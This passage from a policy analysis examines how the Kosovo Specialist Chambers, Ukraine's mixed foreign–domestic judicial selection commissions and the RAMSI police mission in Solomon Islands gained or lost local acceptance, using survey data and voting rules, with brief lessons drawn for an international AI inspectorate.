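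Later events supported the concern about witnesses. In September 2020 the KLA veterans' association said it had received more than 4,000 leaked files, some naming protected witnesses, and it passed many of them to the media. The judges in Thaçi's trial described a "persistent climate of witness intimidation" and said that several prosecution witnesses had taken back earlier statements or lied (Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026)). Having foreign staff in The Hague evidently did not prevent this, because the witnesses and their families still lived in Kosovo. But a judge living among the defendants' supporters would have been exposed to the same pressure.

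### Attempts to abolish or change the court

In December 2017, a few months after parties linked to the KLA formed a government, a group of members of parliament tried to revoke the law establishing the court. They gave up after the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy warned of "severe negative consequences", according to LSE.

Thaçi, by then president, tried another approach in August 2020, proposing a constitutional amendment that would give parliament more say over how long the court lasted. The foreign judges of the Specialist Chambers' own constitutional chamber rejected it. The court can close only after the EU formally notifies Kosovo that the court's work is complete. In Guatemala, by contrast, CICIG's mandate expired when the government declined to renew it. Kosovo's politicians cannot end the court this way, which helps explain both why it has lasted and why many people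 see it as an imposition.

Thaçi resigned and went to The Hague in November 2020, after the court confirmed his indictment. On 16 September 2026 the judges convicted him and three other former KLA leaders of arbitrary detention, cruel treatment, torture and the murder of 96 people. They acquitted all four of crimes against humanity because the prosecutor had not proved a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Prosecutors had asked for 45 years for each man, according to Albeu's *The verdict for the former KLA leaders is expected to carry weight* (2026). Thaçi and Jakup Krasniqi received 25 years each, Kadri Veseli 18 and Rexhep Selimi 13.

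The judgment is not final. In November the court sentenced Thaçi to a further 17 months for offences related to obstruction of justice (Albeu's *The new verdict against Thaçi and the risk of new tensions*).

The partial acquittals and lower sentences suggest that the judges did not simply do what the prosecutor wanted, but these outcomes did little to calm the reaction in Kosovo. OBCT's *Kosovo, anger and disappointment for the conviction of KLA leaders* (2026) reports both emotions there. Protesters gathered in the capital, Pristina, two days later.

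E-International Relations' *Changing the Rules Midway* explains that parliament also responded, amending the court's founding law on a proposal from Thaçi's party, the PDK. Changing the constitution would have required the votes of two-thirds of all members and two-thirds of those in seats reserved for minorities, so parliament used an ordinary law. The PDK then asked the president to send the law back because of problems with carrying it out. In the week of the November sentence, the party announced a deal with the Vetëvendosje movement on a new draft.

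The EU insists that Kosovo respect the verdict. The analyst Agon Maliqi told Radio Free Europe that the EU had no concrete way to punish harsh rhetoric about the court, but that changing the law without consulting it could cost Kosovo political support. As of late November 2026, the dispute over the new draft was unresolved.

### What Albanians and Serbs in Kosovo thought

Two household surveys break down opinion in Kosovo by ethnic group. *Public perception of the Kosovo Specialist Court* (Warren, Koliqi and colleagues, 2017) reports an April 2017 survey of 853 Albanians, 402 Serbs and 101 members of other minorities. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and its Kosovan partner Integra commissioned a follow-up survey of 815 Albanians, 150 Serbs and 100 others, which took place in September 2020, just before the court made its first indictments public.

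| Answer | Albanians | Serbs | Other minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate is fair, 2017 (calculated without non-answers) | 16.4% | 52.3% | 31.7% |
| Mandate is fair, 2020 (without non-answers) | 16.5% | 56.0% | 40.0% |
| Court is likely to bring perpetrators to justice, 2017 | 60.0% | 28.9% | 58.4% |
| Trust the court to bring justice for victims, 2020 | 39.0% | 7.0% | 51.2% |
| Court is a good thing for Kosovo, 2020 | 24.7% | 48.4% | 46.2% |

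To ask about fairness, interviewers in both years explained that the court would prosecute only crimes in the Marty report, which mainly covers the KLA, and then asked, "How do you see this arrangement?" Albanian opinion hardly changed between the surveys.

The questions about justice are harder to compare. In 2017 interviewers asked how likely the court was to "bring to justice those who committed serious war crimes". In 2020 they asked how much people trusted it to "bring justice for the victims". A person could expect convictions but doubt that those convictions would bring victims justice, so the new wording may explain some of the fall among Albanians.

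Serbs seem to have become less certain about the court rather than more trusting of it. Schenkel concludes that their trust rose slightly, because the share who doubted the court fell from 69% to 56%. But the share who believed in it also fell, from 29% to 7%, while the share who didn't know or didn't answer rose from 1% to 37%. Any conclusion is tentative, because there were only 150 Serb interviews in 2020.

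Later evidence is more limited. In 2022 the court's president, Ekaterina Trendafilova, cited the court's 2021 poll, in which most people expected fair proceedings. *Specialja tenton të nxirret me një sondazh misterioz*, a Kosovan news site's report of her remarks, called the poll mysterious. In July 2022 a poll by the television channel Klan Kosova found that 44.7% thought the whole KLA was on trial (Periskopi's *Citizens think special charges against Thaci and others are against all KLA*). I give both polls less weight than the household surveys because the court and the broadcaster each had an interest in the subject.

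### Staffing, location and defendants

The courts for Cambodia and Kosovo differed in more than their judges' nationality. The ECCC worked in Cambodia, while the Kosovo court works abroad. Cambodia's government had asked for help and negotiated for a majority of Cambodian judges, while Kosovo's government agreed to its court under pressure from its allies. The Khmer Rouge had lost power decades before the trials, but former KLA leaders were running Kosovo when its court began. Any of these differences could affect acceptance.

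Opinion within Kosovo is more informative because Albanians and Serbs were judging the same court, with the same foreign staff in the same city. Among those with an opinion, Serbs were more than three times as likely as Albanians to call its mandate fair. The obvious explanation is that the court was trying former KLA members. The two groups differ in other ways too, but neither the court's location nor its staffing can explain the gap by itself.

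The 2017 survey also partly separates objections to the mandate from doubts about international judges. Among Albanians, 76.4% called the mandate unfair, but only 42.2% said that a court outside Kosovo with international judges and prosecutors could not give the accused a fair trial. So a sizeable group objected to the choice of defendants but thought foreigners could try them fairly. Serbs were much happier with the mandate, but 67.4% doubted that such a court could hold a fair trial. Serbs in focus groups said this was because earlier international courts had failed Serb victims.

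In 2020 interviewers asked all respondents for the main reason the court might be a bad thing. Among Albanians, 53.9% chose "one-sided justice", 31.6% chose the complaint that not all perpetrators would face justice, and only 9.7% chose "just an international game". This fits the view that who the defendants were mattered more than foreign control, but the list of answers included none about foreign judges.

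Serbia offers a rough comparison from the other side, since the Yugoslavia tribunal, also an international court in The Hague, prosecuted many Serbs. EJIL: Talk!'s *Public Opinion Survey in Serbia Sheds Light on ICTY Legacy* reports widespread denial of the crimes and entrenched ethnic bias in Serbia. People seem to judge such courts largely by whether the defendants are from their own side.

Staffing still caused resentment in Kosovo. Albanians in the 2017 focus groups complained that they could not apply for jobs at the court while citizens of Serbia could. This was wrong about the prosecutor's office, since Serbia is neither in the EU nor one of the five other countries that supply its staff. A false belief about who works for a foreign body can therefore make that body seem more imposed, and publishing the staffing rules prominently would be an easy way to challenge it.

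Kosovo's allies did press for the court's creation, and in 2017, 77.6% of Albanians named that pressure as a reason for it. Only 28% named the failure of earlier courts to prosecute senior KLA figures.

Putting the court in The Hague caused problems unrelated to its foreign staff. In April 2026, Kosovo's ombudsperson, Naim Qelaj, presented a report by British lawyers that criticised long detention before judgment. He said that defendants were worse off because they could not be released in the Netherlands (Sulaj (2026), in *Raporti ndërkombëtar konfirmon shqetësimet për paraburgimin dhe kufizimet në Gjykatën Speciale*). Thaçi spent almost six years in custody before the verdict. However, one Albanian woman in a focus group said that she would be willing to testify if she could do so abroad.

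To make up for the distance, the court held 75 public meetings in local communities between 2018 and February 2021, which about 1,700 people attended. Yet the share of people who felt at least somewhat informed about the court fell from 52% in 2017 to 34.4% in 2020, and no more than a handful in either year knew that its cases came from the Marty report. The meetings may have helped those who attended, but 1,700 people are too few to change national opinion, especially when politicians and veterans were telling television audiences something different.

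Better information might not have made the court more popular, either. In 2017, 35.4% of Albanians who considered themselves well informed mistakenly thought it would prosecute corruption. Some people in focus groups welcomed the court for that reason, expecting it to "cleanse the political scene". The court would have lost their support if they had been accurately informed.

### Whether local judges bring acceptance or political control

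Supporters of mixed courts expect local judges to make a court more acceptable, partly because those judges can explain a verdict to their own society. Critics reply that a government that can influence its judges can influence the court through them.

The Cambodian case supports the reply more than the claim. Having a majority of Cambodian judges probably helped persuade the government to agree to the court, which might otherwise not have existed. It also kept the cases the government opposed from reaching trial. Lee notes that the court spent more than $330 million and prosecuted only five people. That limited scope may have been part of what made the court acceptable to the Cambodian government.

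In Kosovo, local judges would have brought little public trust to a court. A Group for Legal and Political Studies survey published in November 2026 found that about 60% of people believed politics influenced justice institutions, and only 43.9% thought judges based their decisions on evidence and law (Albeu's *GLPS*). Albanian judges on the Thaçi panel might have made a conviction harder to call anti-Albanian. They might equally have acquitted him out of fear, or convicted him and had to leave the country.

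Foreign judges can bring political control too. After the war, UN and then EU missions put foreign judges and prosecutors into Kosovo's own justice system. The UN mission identified almost 1,200 possible war crimes but filed indictments in only ten cases in eight years, and its EU successor filed 22 in the following decade. Marty accused the international organisations in Kosovo of putting short-term stability ahead of justice. If he was right, foreign officials spared powerful suspects for their own reasons, without instructions from a local government. Albanians have some reason to suspect that allied governments influence the present court, though such influence would not easily explain its long sentences for former allies.

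Hehir (2019) argues in *Lessons Learned?* that external pressure "by definition" compromised the Kosovo court's local legitimacy. His interviews and other research in Kosovo support the finding that few people there accepted the court. But "by definition" is too strong, because whether people accept a body that outsiders pushed for is an empirical question. In 2017, three-fifths of Albanians expected the court to bring war criminals to justice, even though most of them knew about the pressure.

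A wider mandate might have helped more than a mixed bench. Kosovo's former prime minister Albin Kurti says he asked Trendafilova in 2022 whether the court could also take cases about Serbian crimes (Kosovo Online's *Trials of Serbs before the Specialized chambers in The Hague*). Such cases would have had limited practical value while most Serbian suspects lived in Serbia, out of Kosovo's reach, but Albanians would at least have seen the court apply the same rule to both sides. An AI inspectorate that examined only one country's companies, or only the leading one, would invite the same complaint of one-sidedness, and adding that country's citizens to the team would not resolve it.

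Designers who want local members without government control can change how those members are chosen. Ukraine did this by giving foreign experts a vote in selecting its judges.

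## Foreign experts in the selection of Ukraine's judges and anti-corruption officials

Foreign experts help choose Ukraine's judges, whereas in Cambodia and Kosovo foreigners served as judges themselves. Since 2018 they have held seats on a series of national commissions that vet candidates for courts and law enforcement agencies. Foreigners make up at most half of the voting members, but the rules let them block candidates and, on most of the commissions, break ties.

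*Competition Commissions with the Participation of International (Foreign) Experts* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian policy group Agency for Legislative Initiatives, gives two reasons for including foreign experts on selection commissions. The Ukrainian public had little trust in the courts, and Ukraine had made promises to its international partners. Supporters tend to stress the public's distrust, while opponents tend to stress the promises.

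### A veto over anti-corruption judges

In June 2018, Ukraine passed a law creating the High Anti-Corruption Court. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Ukraine’s Bold Experiment* attributes the law to lobbying by Ukrainian civic groups and pressure from donors, chiefly the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It describes the law's role for foreigners in choosing the judges as unprecedented.

Six foreign experts help select judges for Ukraine's anti-corruption court as members of the Public Council of International Experts (PCIE). Each must have at least five years' experience in other countries of judging or prosecuting corruption cases, or of supervising corruption investigations. International organisations that work with Ukraine against corruption nominate them, and the High Qualification Commission of Judges, the Ukrainian body that selects judges, appoints them. The commission chose the first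 six in November 2018. Kyiv Post's *Foreigners nominated to help in selection of anti-graft court judges* had reported 12 nominees, so the commission had some choice, but only among names the international organisations had supplied.

If at least three PCIE members doubt a candidate, they can call a joint meeting with the qualification commission. The candidate then needs the votes of a majority of the two bodies' combined members, including at least half of the PCIE members.

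When all 16 seats on the qualification commission are filled, 16 Ukrainians and six foreigners vote on each candidate. A candidate needs 12 of the 22 votes, including at least three from the foreigners. Four foreigners can therefore remove a candidate whom all 16 Ukrainians and the other two foreigners support. A candidate backed by all six foreigners still needs six Ukrainian votes, so the foreigners can block a decision but not make one alone, as with Cambodia's supermajority.

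The PCIE challenged its first eight candidates on 4 January 2019. Ukrinform's *International experts initiate veto on eight candidates for Ukraine's Anti-Corruption Court* describes this as the start of a veto, but the joint meeting could still clear any of them, so eight is not the number of candidates the PCIE eventually stopped.

In a later competition for 25 posts on the court, the PCIE asked in February 2026 for a joint meeting on all 73 candidates, according to Ukrainian Judiciary's *PCIE initiates a special joint meeting with the HQCJ* (2026). Reviewing every candidate takes longer, but no candidate can complain that foreigners singled them out.

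### From a veto to a casting vote

Later commissions gave foreign experts fewer seats but more power. The Ethics Council, which began work in November 2021, vets candidates for the High Council of Justice, which oversees judges' appointments and discipline. The Ethics Council has three Ukrainian members proposed by the country's Council of Judges and three members proposed by foreign or international organisations.

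A decision needs a majority that includes at least two of the foreign-nominated members. If the vote is tied, the members vote again. If the second vote is also tied, the side with at least two foreign-nominated members wins. The table shows how these rules apply when all six members vote.

| Ukrainians in favour | Foreigners in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Fails, despite four votes out of six |
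| 2 | 2 | Passes |
| 2 | 1 | Fails after a second tie |
| 1 | 2 | Passes after a second tie |
| 0 | 3 | Passes after a second tie |

Two foreign members can block a candidate whom everyone else supports. Three can approve a candidate whom every Ukrainian member opposes, which the PCIE could never do.

Ukraine used much the same rule for the commissions that choose disciplinary inspectors for judges, candidates for the Constitutional Court, and members of the qualification commission. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Decisions of Selection Commissions with the Participation of International Experts* (2026) says the foreign experts' votes are "always decisive", though the details of the rule differ enough between commissions to confuse people. It recommends reviewing the casting vote in future.

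From January 2022 to November 2025, 27 foreigners and 19 Ukrainians served on these bodies. Eight of the foreigners came from the United States, four from Lithuania, and the rest from Canada or other European countries. Five served on more than one commission. Few people have the right experience, and someone who has already vetted Ukrainian judges presumably does it better the second time. But appointing the same few people repeatedly makes it easier for critics to portray them as a foreign clique.

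The work also gives foreigners access to sensitive information. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives found no rules on what commission members and their staff may see about candidates serving in the military, even though details of their postings and duties could help an enemy. It proposes limiting access and keeping a list, for each candidate, of everyone who has received their documents. An AI company might want a similar list of everyone who had read its files.

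### Six members or seven

Ukraine's Constitutional Court can strike down laws, so politicians care a great deal about who sits on it. In 2022 parliament considered creating an Advisory Group of Experts to vet candidates for the court. The president, parliament and the Congress of Judges would each name one member, and foreign partners would name three.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's member states on constitutional law, issued an urgent opinion that November. It asked for a time limit on international participation and for a Ukrainian authority to formally appoint the foreign members (Ukrinform's *Venice Commission issues urgent opinion on draft law on selecting candidate judges*). Both measures would help with acceptance, since the foreign members' authority would come from Ukraine and would be temporary.

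European Pravda's *Blow to judicial reform* (2025) criticizes this opinion for accepting a weakened group with non-binding findings and no decisive vote for its foreign members. Parliament passed the law on 13 December with a six-member group. On 19 December, after criticism from civic groups, the Venice Commission recommended making the findings binding and adding a seventh, foreign member, but President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law anyway.

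The argument for a seventh member was that three Ukrainians who followed political instructions could otherwise block the group's decisions. Under the law as passed, the group could not decide anything without Ukrainian votes, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Venice Commission publishes conclusions on draft law on Constitutional Court reform*. The European Commission, which had made reform of the court one of seven conditions for Ukraine's progress towards EU membership, also pressed for the extra seat. Pressure came from inside Ukraine too, where the opposition politician Iryna Herashchenko feared that the authorities would take control of the court and said her party had wanted eight members, including foreigners and representatives of the public (Espreso's *Venice Commission conclusion was expected*).

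In 2023 Ukraine kept the six seats but gave the foreigners a decisive vote. The Venice Commission welcomed the change but regretted that there was still no seventh member, according to Kyiv Independent's *Venice Commission*. The compromise may have given the foreigners more power than a seventh seat would have. In a group of seven deciding by simple majority, three Ukrainians and one foreigner could have approved a candidate, but those four votes are not enough under the rule Ukraine adopted. But a seventh seat would have created a visible foreign majority, and a government worried about appearances might well prefer a complicated voting rule.

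The Advisory Group of Experts started work in November 2023. Two years later, when members of parliament proposed to change its role, it voted 5–0 to ask the Venice Commission for an urgent opinion (Advisory Group of Experts' *Minutes No. 19*). All three Ukrainian members and two of the foreign members voted in favour, so the group did not split by nationality on this question.

### Three votes against three

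The Economic Security Bureau investigates economic crime, and businesses had accused it of harassment and extortion. A June 2024 law provided for a new head, chosen through a commission of three government nominees and three international experts, with the experts' votes again deciding a tie.

On 24 June 2025 the commission announced during a live broadcast that Oleksandr Tsyvinskyi, a detective at the National Anti-Corruption Bureau, had won. All three Ukrainian members had opposed him and all three foreign members had supported him, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's economic crimes bureau remains leaderless amid government interference*. The vote was a clear test of whether a government would accept an official whom only foreigners had chosen.

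In July the cabinet turned him down, citing a letter from the security service about alleged links to Russia, and asked the commission to submit other names. Members of parliament and businesses protested. On 6 August the government, under a new prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, appointed him after further checks and a polygraph test. She said there were no objections to his candidacy, according to LIGA's *“Common sense has prevailed”*.

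Ukraine had promised the EU and the IMF a new director by the end of July, and Babel's *NABU detective chief inspector Oleksandr Tsyvinsky was elected as the candidate* reported that $3 billion in aid depended on a proper competition. The money, the change of prime minister, the businesses' anger and the results of the checks could all have contributed to the appointment, so although the government eventually complied, it may not have accepted the foreigners' right to choose.

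A country at war has good reason to check its officials for links to the enemy. But when the check comes after the commission votes, the government can use it to reject a result it dislikes. Completing security checks before the vote would protect the country equally well and give less reason for suspicion.

### The charge of outside control

Iryna Lutsenko, the president's representative in parliament, was already raising this objection in February 2018, while the anti-corruption court was still a bill. She told journalists that foreign experts could not fully select a Ukrainian court. "We are a sovereign state," she said (Kyiv Post).

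The most detailed legal objection was a petition that 56 members of parliament filed with the Constitutional Court on 20 December 2024. Former prime minister Yulia Tymoshenko was one of their two representatives. They challenged foreigners' role in selecting judges and officials of the anti-corruption, prosecution, customs and public audit agencies. They argued that foreigners may advise but cannot share in forming state bodies, because the constitution makes the people the only source of power and gives citizens the right to take part in running the state. They added that relying on foreigners in wartime showed distrust of a people defending their country's independence.

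The usual reply to the charge that foreigners are exercising public power is that the commissions only assist, and that a Ukrainian authority makes each appointment. Ukraine's Supreme Court has taken a similar view of most of the commissions, holding that they do not make final decisions and that rejected candidates therefore can't challenge them in court. But a commission's rejection ends the competition for a candidate, whatever the law calls the decision, and under this reasoning the candidate has no appeal.

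The Advisory Group of Experts is an exception. Candidates can challenge some of its decisions, and in February 2025 the Supreme Court's administrative branch recognised that the group exercises authority given to it by the state. This is fairer to candidates, but it also strengthens the petitioners' claim that foreigners share in public power. The petition is awkward for the Constitutional Court to decide because it challenges how the court's own judges are chosen. Any judge the group had cleared would be ruling on a process that helped them get the job.

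In August 2025 members of parliament registered a bill "regarding the restoration of state sovereignty", which would remove foreigners from these bodies and from the management of state property. The Ukrainian National Bar Association supported it in October, arguing that "the Ukrainian people alone have the right to form state authorities" (Ukrainian National Bar Association's *UNBA supported the draft law on restoring sovereignty* (2025)).

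Civic groups answer that the Ukrainian people would not fill the empty seats. The three foreign seats on the commission that chooses the qualification commission's members pass by law to nominees of the prosecutors' council, the Bar Council and an academy of legal sciences, so the bar stands to gain from the foreigners' departure. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Selection Commission Without International Experts* points out that the Bar Council's mandate ran out in November 2022 and that the council extended it without an election, citing the war. In 2025, more than 80 civic groups asked parliament and the president to keep foreigners on such commissions.

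These groups have expertise, and their description of the alternative is hard to dismiss. But they don't necessarily speak for the public, and some rely on foreign money themselves. Sweden, for instance, supported the Agency for Legislative Initiatives' main report. The report criticises the commissions freely, and Swedish support doesn't make its findings wrong, but an opponent of foreign influence will not consider it neutral.

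Tymoshenko has also said that foreign citizens appoint the anti-corruption bodies, "the purpose of whose work we in Ukraine do not know at all". Interfax-Ukraine reports that she would give the task to an assembly of decorated war veterans instead. She exaggerates the foreigners' role, since Ukrainians also sit on the commissions and Ukrainians make the appointments. Her complaint about secrecy is better founded. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives found that some decisions contained only general wording, and that some commissions published their reasons only if the candidate asked. Explaining every decision publicly would answer part of her complaint and would not require removing the foreign experts.

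Not all Ukrainian institutions want the foreign experts removed. The Accounting Chamber, the state's auditor, opposed the parts of the sovereignty bill that would abolish the mixed group of Ukrainian and foreign experts that vets its members (Accounting Chamber of Ukraine (2025)). Members of parliament from the ruling party and two other parties proposed giving foreigners a decisive role in choosing the head of the State Bureau of Investigation.

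### How long the foreigners stay

Ukraine's laws treat foreign participation as temporary. The table gives the limits that the Agency for Legislative Initiatives reports.

| Body | Whom it vets | Foreign-nominated seats | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIE | Judges of the High Anti-Corruption Court | 6 of 6 | May 2026, after an 18-month extension |
| Commission for the qualification commission | Members of the qualification commission | 3 of 6 | Ended 1 June 2025 |
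| Advisory Group of Experts | Constitutional Court judges | 3 of 6 | Three-year terms from October 2023, renewable once |
| Ethics Council | Members of the High Council of Justice | 3 of 6 | Six-year terms from November 2021 |
| Expert Council | Judges of two new administrative courts | 3 of 6 | Three-year terms from September 2025 |
| Commission for disciplinary inspectors | Inspectors who investigate judges | 3 of 6 | 19 October 2030 |

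Going by these dates, foreigners still had a role on several commissions in late 2026, but the PCIE's extended term had run out and the first terms of the Advisory Group's members had ended. The Public Integrity Council, a body of 20 Ukrainians from civic groups, law and journalism, was due to take over the PCIE's work.

Both sides cite the Venice Commission on time limits. The 56 petitioners quote its October 2020 opinion, in which it said that such bodies should exist for a transitional period, until they achieved the planned results, and that a permanent system could raise questions of constitutional sovereignty. But the opinion didn't make foreign participation unlawful in the meantime, so it matters who decides when the transition is over.

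The foreign experts' role is meant to be temporary, but efforts to prolong it continue. Parliament has already extended the PCIE once, and a bill of June 2025 would return foreigners for three years to the commission that selects members of the qualification commission. That November, the European Commission asked Ukraine to continue using them there and to involve independent experts nominated by international partners in choosing Supreme Court judges. Supporters can argue that the courts are not yet ready for the experts to leave, while opponents can argue that the repeated efforts to extend the measure show it is not temporary. A published condition for ending the experts' role, such as a set number of vetted judges in office, would help both sides see how close the end was.

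### Trust in courts, agencies and foreigners

The case for foreign members often begins with surveys showing that Ukrainians distrust their courts. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives cites surveys by the National Agency on Corruption Prevention and the Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian think tank, as evidence of how much Ukrainians trust the courts. But a person can distrust judges without wanting foreigners to help choose them. A survey on acceptance would need to specify that the foreigners can outvote the Ukrainians, because "international participation" sounds much milder.

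The protests of July 2025 are also indirect evidence. On 22 July parliament changed the powers of the National Anti-Corruption Bureau and the specialised anti-corruption prosecutors, and Zelensky signed the law the same day. Critics said it would let the government interfere in major cases. One protester, a young veteran, said the fight against corruption was going back ten years (*Ukraine's Anti-Corruption Agencies Say Zelenskyy's New Draft Bill 'Restores' Their Independence*). Zelensky then proposed a bill to restore the agencies' independence, and parliament passed it.

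The Agency for Legislative Initiatives argued that the weeks of the protests showed it was far too early to drop foreign experts. That may be right about the government's intentions, but the protesters were defending Ukrainian agencies with Ukrainian staff, and did not necessarily want foreigners on selection commissions. Some could have supported independent agencies and also agreed with Tymoshenko about who should pick the agencies' leaders.

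### Consent when money depends on it

For most of these commissions, the law allows only organisations that have recently given Ukraine assistance with judicial reform or fighting corruption to nominate the foreign members. Some link between aid and nomination makes sense, since these organisations know the subject and the country. But it also means that donors help choose the officials, and Ukraine's government agreed to this while it depended on donors to survive a war.

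One view is that such consent is still real. Ukraine asked to join the EU, and existing members may reasonably want to know that a new member's courts are honest. Lenders can also expect protection against theft. The Economic Security Bureau was supposed to monitor how Ukraine used international aid, so donors have a better claim to help choose its leadership than to help choose the head of the national library.

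The opposite view is that a government that needs $3 billion to keep fighting can't freely refuse the terms. Parliament voted for the laws, but its members knew Ukraine would lose the money if they didn't. Tymoshenko's group can argue that voters never had a real choice.

Ukraine's record lies between these views, because parliament has refused or delayed several things its partners wanted. It never added the seventh member to the Advisory Group. It let the foreign experts' mandate expire on the commission that selects members of the qualification commission, and in 2025 only 219 members voted to approve a mixed council for the Accounting Chamber, too few for it to pass (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine Reforms Tracker Weekly Issue 36*). Since parliament can refuse this often, its approvals amount to more than nominal consent. But the refusals also suggest that some politicians support foreign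 experts only while there is a penalty for dropping them.

The same doubt would apply to an AI inspectorate if countries needed certification to buy advanced chips, as Belfield proposes. Exporters could reduce the pressure by requiring good oversight rather than foreign inspectors. A country that could show its own inspectors were competent and independent could then send the foreigners home without losing access to chips, so a decision to keep them would be stronger evidence that it accepted them.

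## Australian-led police missions in Solomon Islands and Papua New Guinea

Unlike the foreign experts who help decide who becomes a judge in Ukraine, foreign police officers can search homes and arrest people. Australia led two police missions in the Pacific in the 2000s. The Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) lasted from 2003 to 2017, and large majorities told interviewers they supported it. In Papua New Guinea, Australian officers had worked in the national police for a few months when the Supreme Court struck down much of the law behind their deployment, and Australia withdrew them.

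### An invited force

RAMSI followed five years of violence. In 1998 militants on Guadalcanal, the island where the capital, Honiara, is located, began forcing people from the island of Malaita to leave. A Malaitan militia took over Honiara in 2000 and overthrew the prime minister. In *RAMSI*, the historian Clive Moore (2013) cites a truth commission's figure of about 244 deaths from the conflict and says the police had collaborated with the Malaitan militia.

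Moore says three prime ministers pleaded with Australia to intervene. The Pacific Islands Forum, the organisation of the region's governments, backed the mission under a declaration that allows intervention when a member state invites it. Fraenkel (2014), in *Looking to a future without RAMSI*, points out that RAMSI therefore depended on the state not having collapsed, and that, unlike the international missions in Kosovo and East Timor, it never took over the government. The public also seemed to want the mission. Roughan (2004), in *People Speak To RAMSI!*, reports that a local group polled 2,100 people three weeks before the troops landed and found that 94% approved.

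The National Parliament of Solomon Islands passed the *Facilitation of International Assistance Act 2003*, which gave foreign police and soldiers all the powers of the local police. The foreign personnel kept their own commanders, needed no visas and paid no income tax. The government could decide which third countries sent police or soldiers, but the act gave it no right to refuse individuals.

Parliament passed the act unanimously, according to an Australian government submission reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Legal mandate*. The World Socialist Web Site (2010), a fierce critic of the mission, says Australia drafted the act and "rammed" it through. Both accounts could be right, since members who badly wanted help had little reason to dispute its wording.

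The act let parliament review the mission every year and end it by passing a resolution. RAMSI stayed if parliament did nothing, whereas CICIG's mandate in Guatemala expired unless the government agreed to renew it.

### The People's Survey

The commercial arm of the Australian National University ran the People's Survey for RAMSI in most years from 2006 to 2013. Solomon Islanders conducted the interviews. According to Komiya and Asaba's *International Intervention in the Solomon Islands by RAMSI* (2023), the main question was "Do you support the presence of RAMSI in Solomon Islands?", and respondents could answer yes, no or undecided.

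The table combines their figures with those from Moore, the Australian Federal Police's reply to a senator (*Question No. 237*), and press reports, including one in the Solomon Times on the two provinces at the centre of the conflict.

| Year | People interviewed | Support, all areas | Guadalcanal | Malaita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | More than 5,000 | 90.4% | 97% | 87% |
| 2008 | 4,304 | 88.8% | 94% | 76% |
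| 2009 | 5,035 | 87.6% | 96% (calculated) | 78% (calculated) |
| 2010 | Nearly 5,000 | 84.4% | – | – |
| 2013 | 3,405 | 86% | – | – |

A smaller survey of 1,085 people in 2006 asked instead whether RAMSI should intervene if violence broke out in a village, and 74.6% said yes. In 2011 a majority again supported the mission. Small changes between years mean little, because the interviewers visited different places each time and the sources do not always agree. RNZ's *RAMSI support drops slightly in yearly survey* (2008), for instance, puts support at 86% for that year.

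People may also have been polite about RAMSI because it had commissioned the survey, but local polls found similar results. In July 2005, 90% of more than 2,500 people polled disagreed that RAMSI should leave quickly, according to Scoop.

Support was lower in Malaita. Komiya and Asaba write that it was higher there, but their own table contradicts this. RAMSI had ended a Malaitan militia's control of the capital, so some Malaitans lost power when it arrived. A former militia member told Komiya that he had been disappointed because he wanted one side to win. Even in the year of lowest support, about three-quarters of Malaitans backed the mission. Men were more likely than women to oppose RAMSI's presence (10.5% against 1.9% in 2009).

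### What people were supporting

Fear of renewed fighting explains much of the support. In 2007, 52.5% of respondents expected violence to return if RAMSI left soon, and another 26.9% thought it might. The 2009 results suggest that fear and support went together, since 58.9% of respondents in Guadalcanal expected violence to return, compared with 41.4% in Malaita. This is weak evidence because it compares only two provinces, which also differed in many other ways.

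Distrust of the local police is a weaker explanation. From 2006 to 2008, more people said they would report a crime to the Solomon Islands police than to RAMSI. In 2006, 68.9% wanted trained Solomon Islanders to provide services, while 25.2% wanted RAMSI to. Dissatisfaction with the local police was still considerable in 2013, according to RNZ's *Solomons requires decades of development support*, but people can be dissatisfied with their local police and still prefer them to RAMSI.

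Most people seem to have wanted Solomon Islanders to do the everyday work, with the foreigners there as backup. One man from Guadalcanal said in the 2007 survey that officers from Guadalcanal and Malaita worked well together when RAMSI was there, but that he expected ill feeling between them without it. On this view, the foreigners were useful because they belonged to neither side. The survey could not test this because, unlike experiments on peacekeepers, it did not vary the officers' nationality. Approval also did not depend on much personal contact. In 2008, 80.9% of respondents had not spoken to anyone from RAMSI in the previous three months.

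### The quarrel with Sogavare

RAMSI was popular, but it still had a serious dispute with the government. In 2006, riots broke out in Honiara after Snyder Rini became prime minister. Moore holds the foreign police largely responsible, because they were mostly in charge and lost control of the crowd. Manasseh Sogavare then took office, and Solomon Islands expelled the Australian high commissioner, Patrick Cole, and the Australian police chief, Shane Castles.

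The dispute was partly about the economic and administrative reforms that came with the police. Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, had called RAMSI an "all or nothing approach", which meant that Solomon Islands had to accept the reforms to get help with security. This made it hard for a government to say that it wanted the police but not the financial advisers. Fraenkel says that politicians gave the reforms little support but lacked the votes or the will to end the mission.

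In 2007 Sogavare asked parliament to conduct the review provided for in the 2003 act, according to the official record of the National Parliament of Solomon Islands. That September the People's Survey found 90% support for RAMSI, and he attacked the survey's timing. His government complained that the surveyors should have worked with the national statistics department (RNZ's *RAMSI releases Solomons survey backing mission presence* (2007)). The department supported the next year's survey.

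Scoop's *FIAA Review Is Our Sovereign Right* quotes Sogavare as saying that neither RAMSI nor the Forum could "usurp" parliament's role. He was right about the law, and the survey didn't refute him, because people can want a mission to stay and still want their parliament to examine its terms. But RAMSI's defenders had some reason to suspect his motives, since the Australian government says in its submission that his government had also threatened to repeal the act.

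Prime Minister Sogavare's government fell in December 2007. The following July, under a government friendlier to the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI), parliament asked its Foreign Relations Committee to review the mission's legal basis. The committee reported in November 2009. The World Socialist Web Site says this was the first formal examination of RAMSI's legal basis, six years after parliament gained the right to hold one every year. Because reviews had not become routine, asking for one looked like an attack on the mission. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by setting the date of each review, and the committee responsible for it, in advance.

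### Australian police in Papua New Guinea

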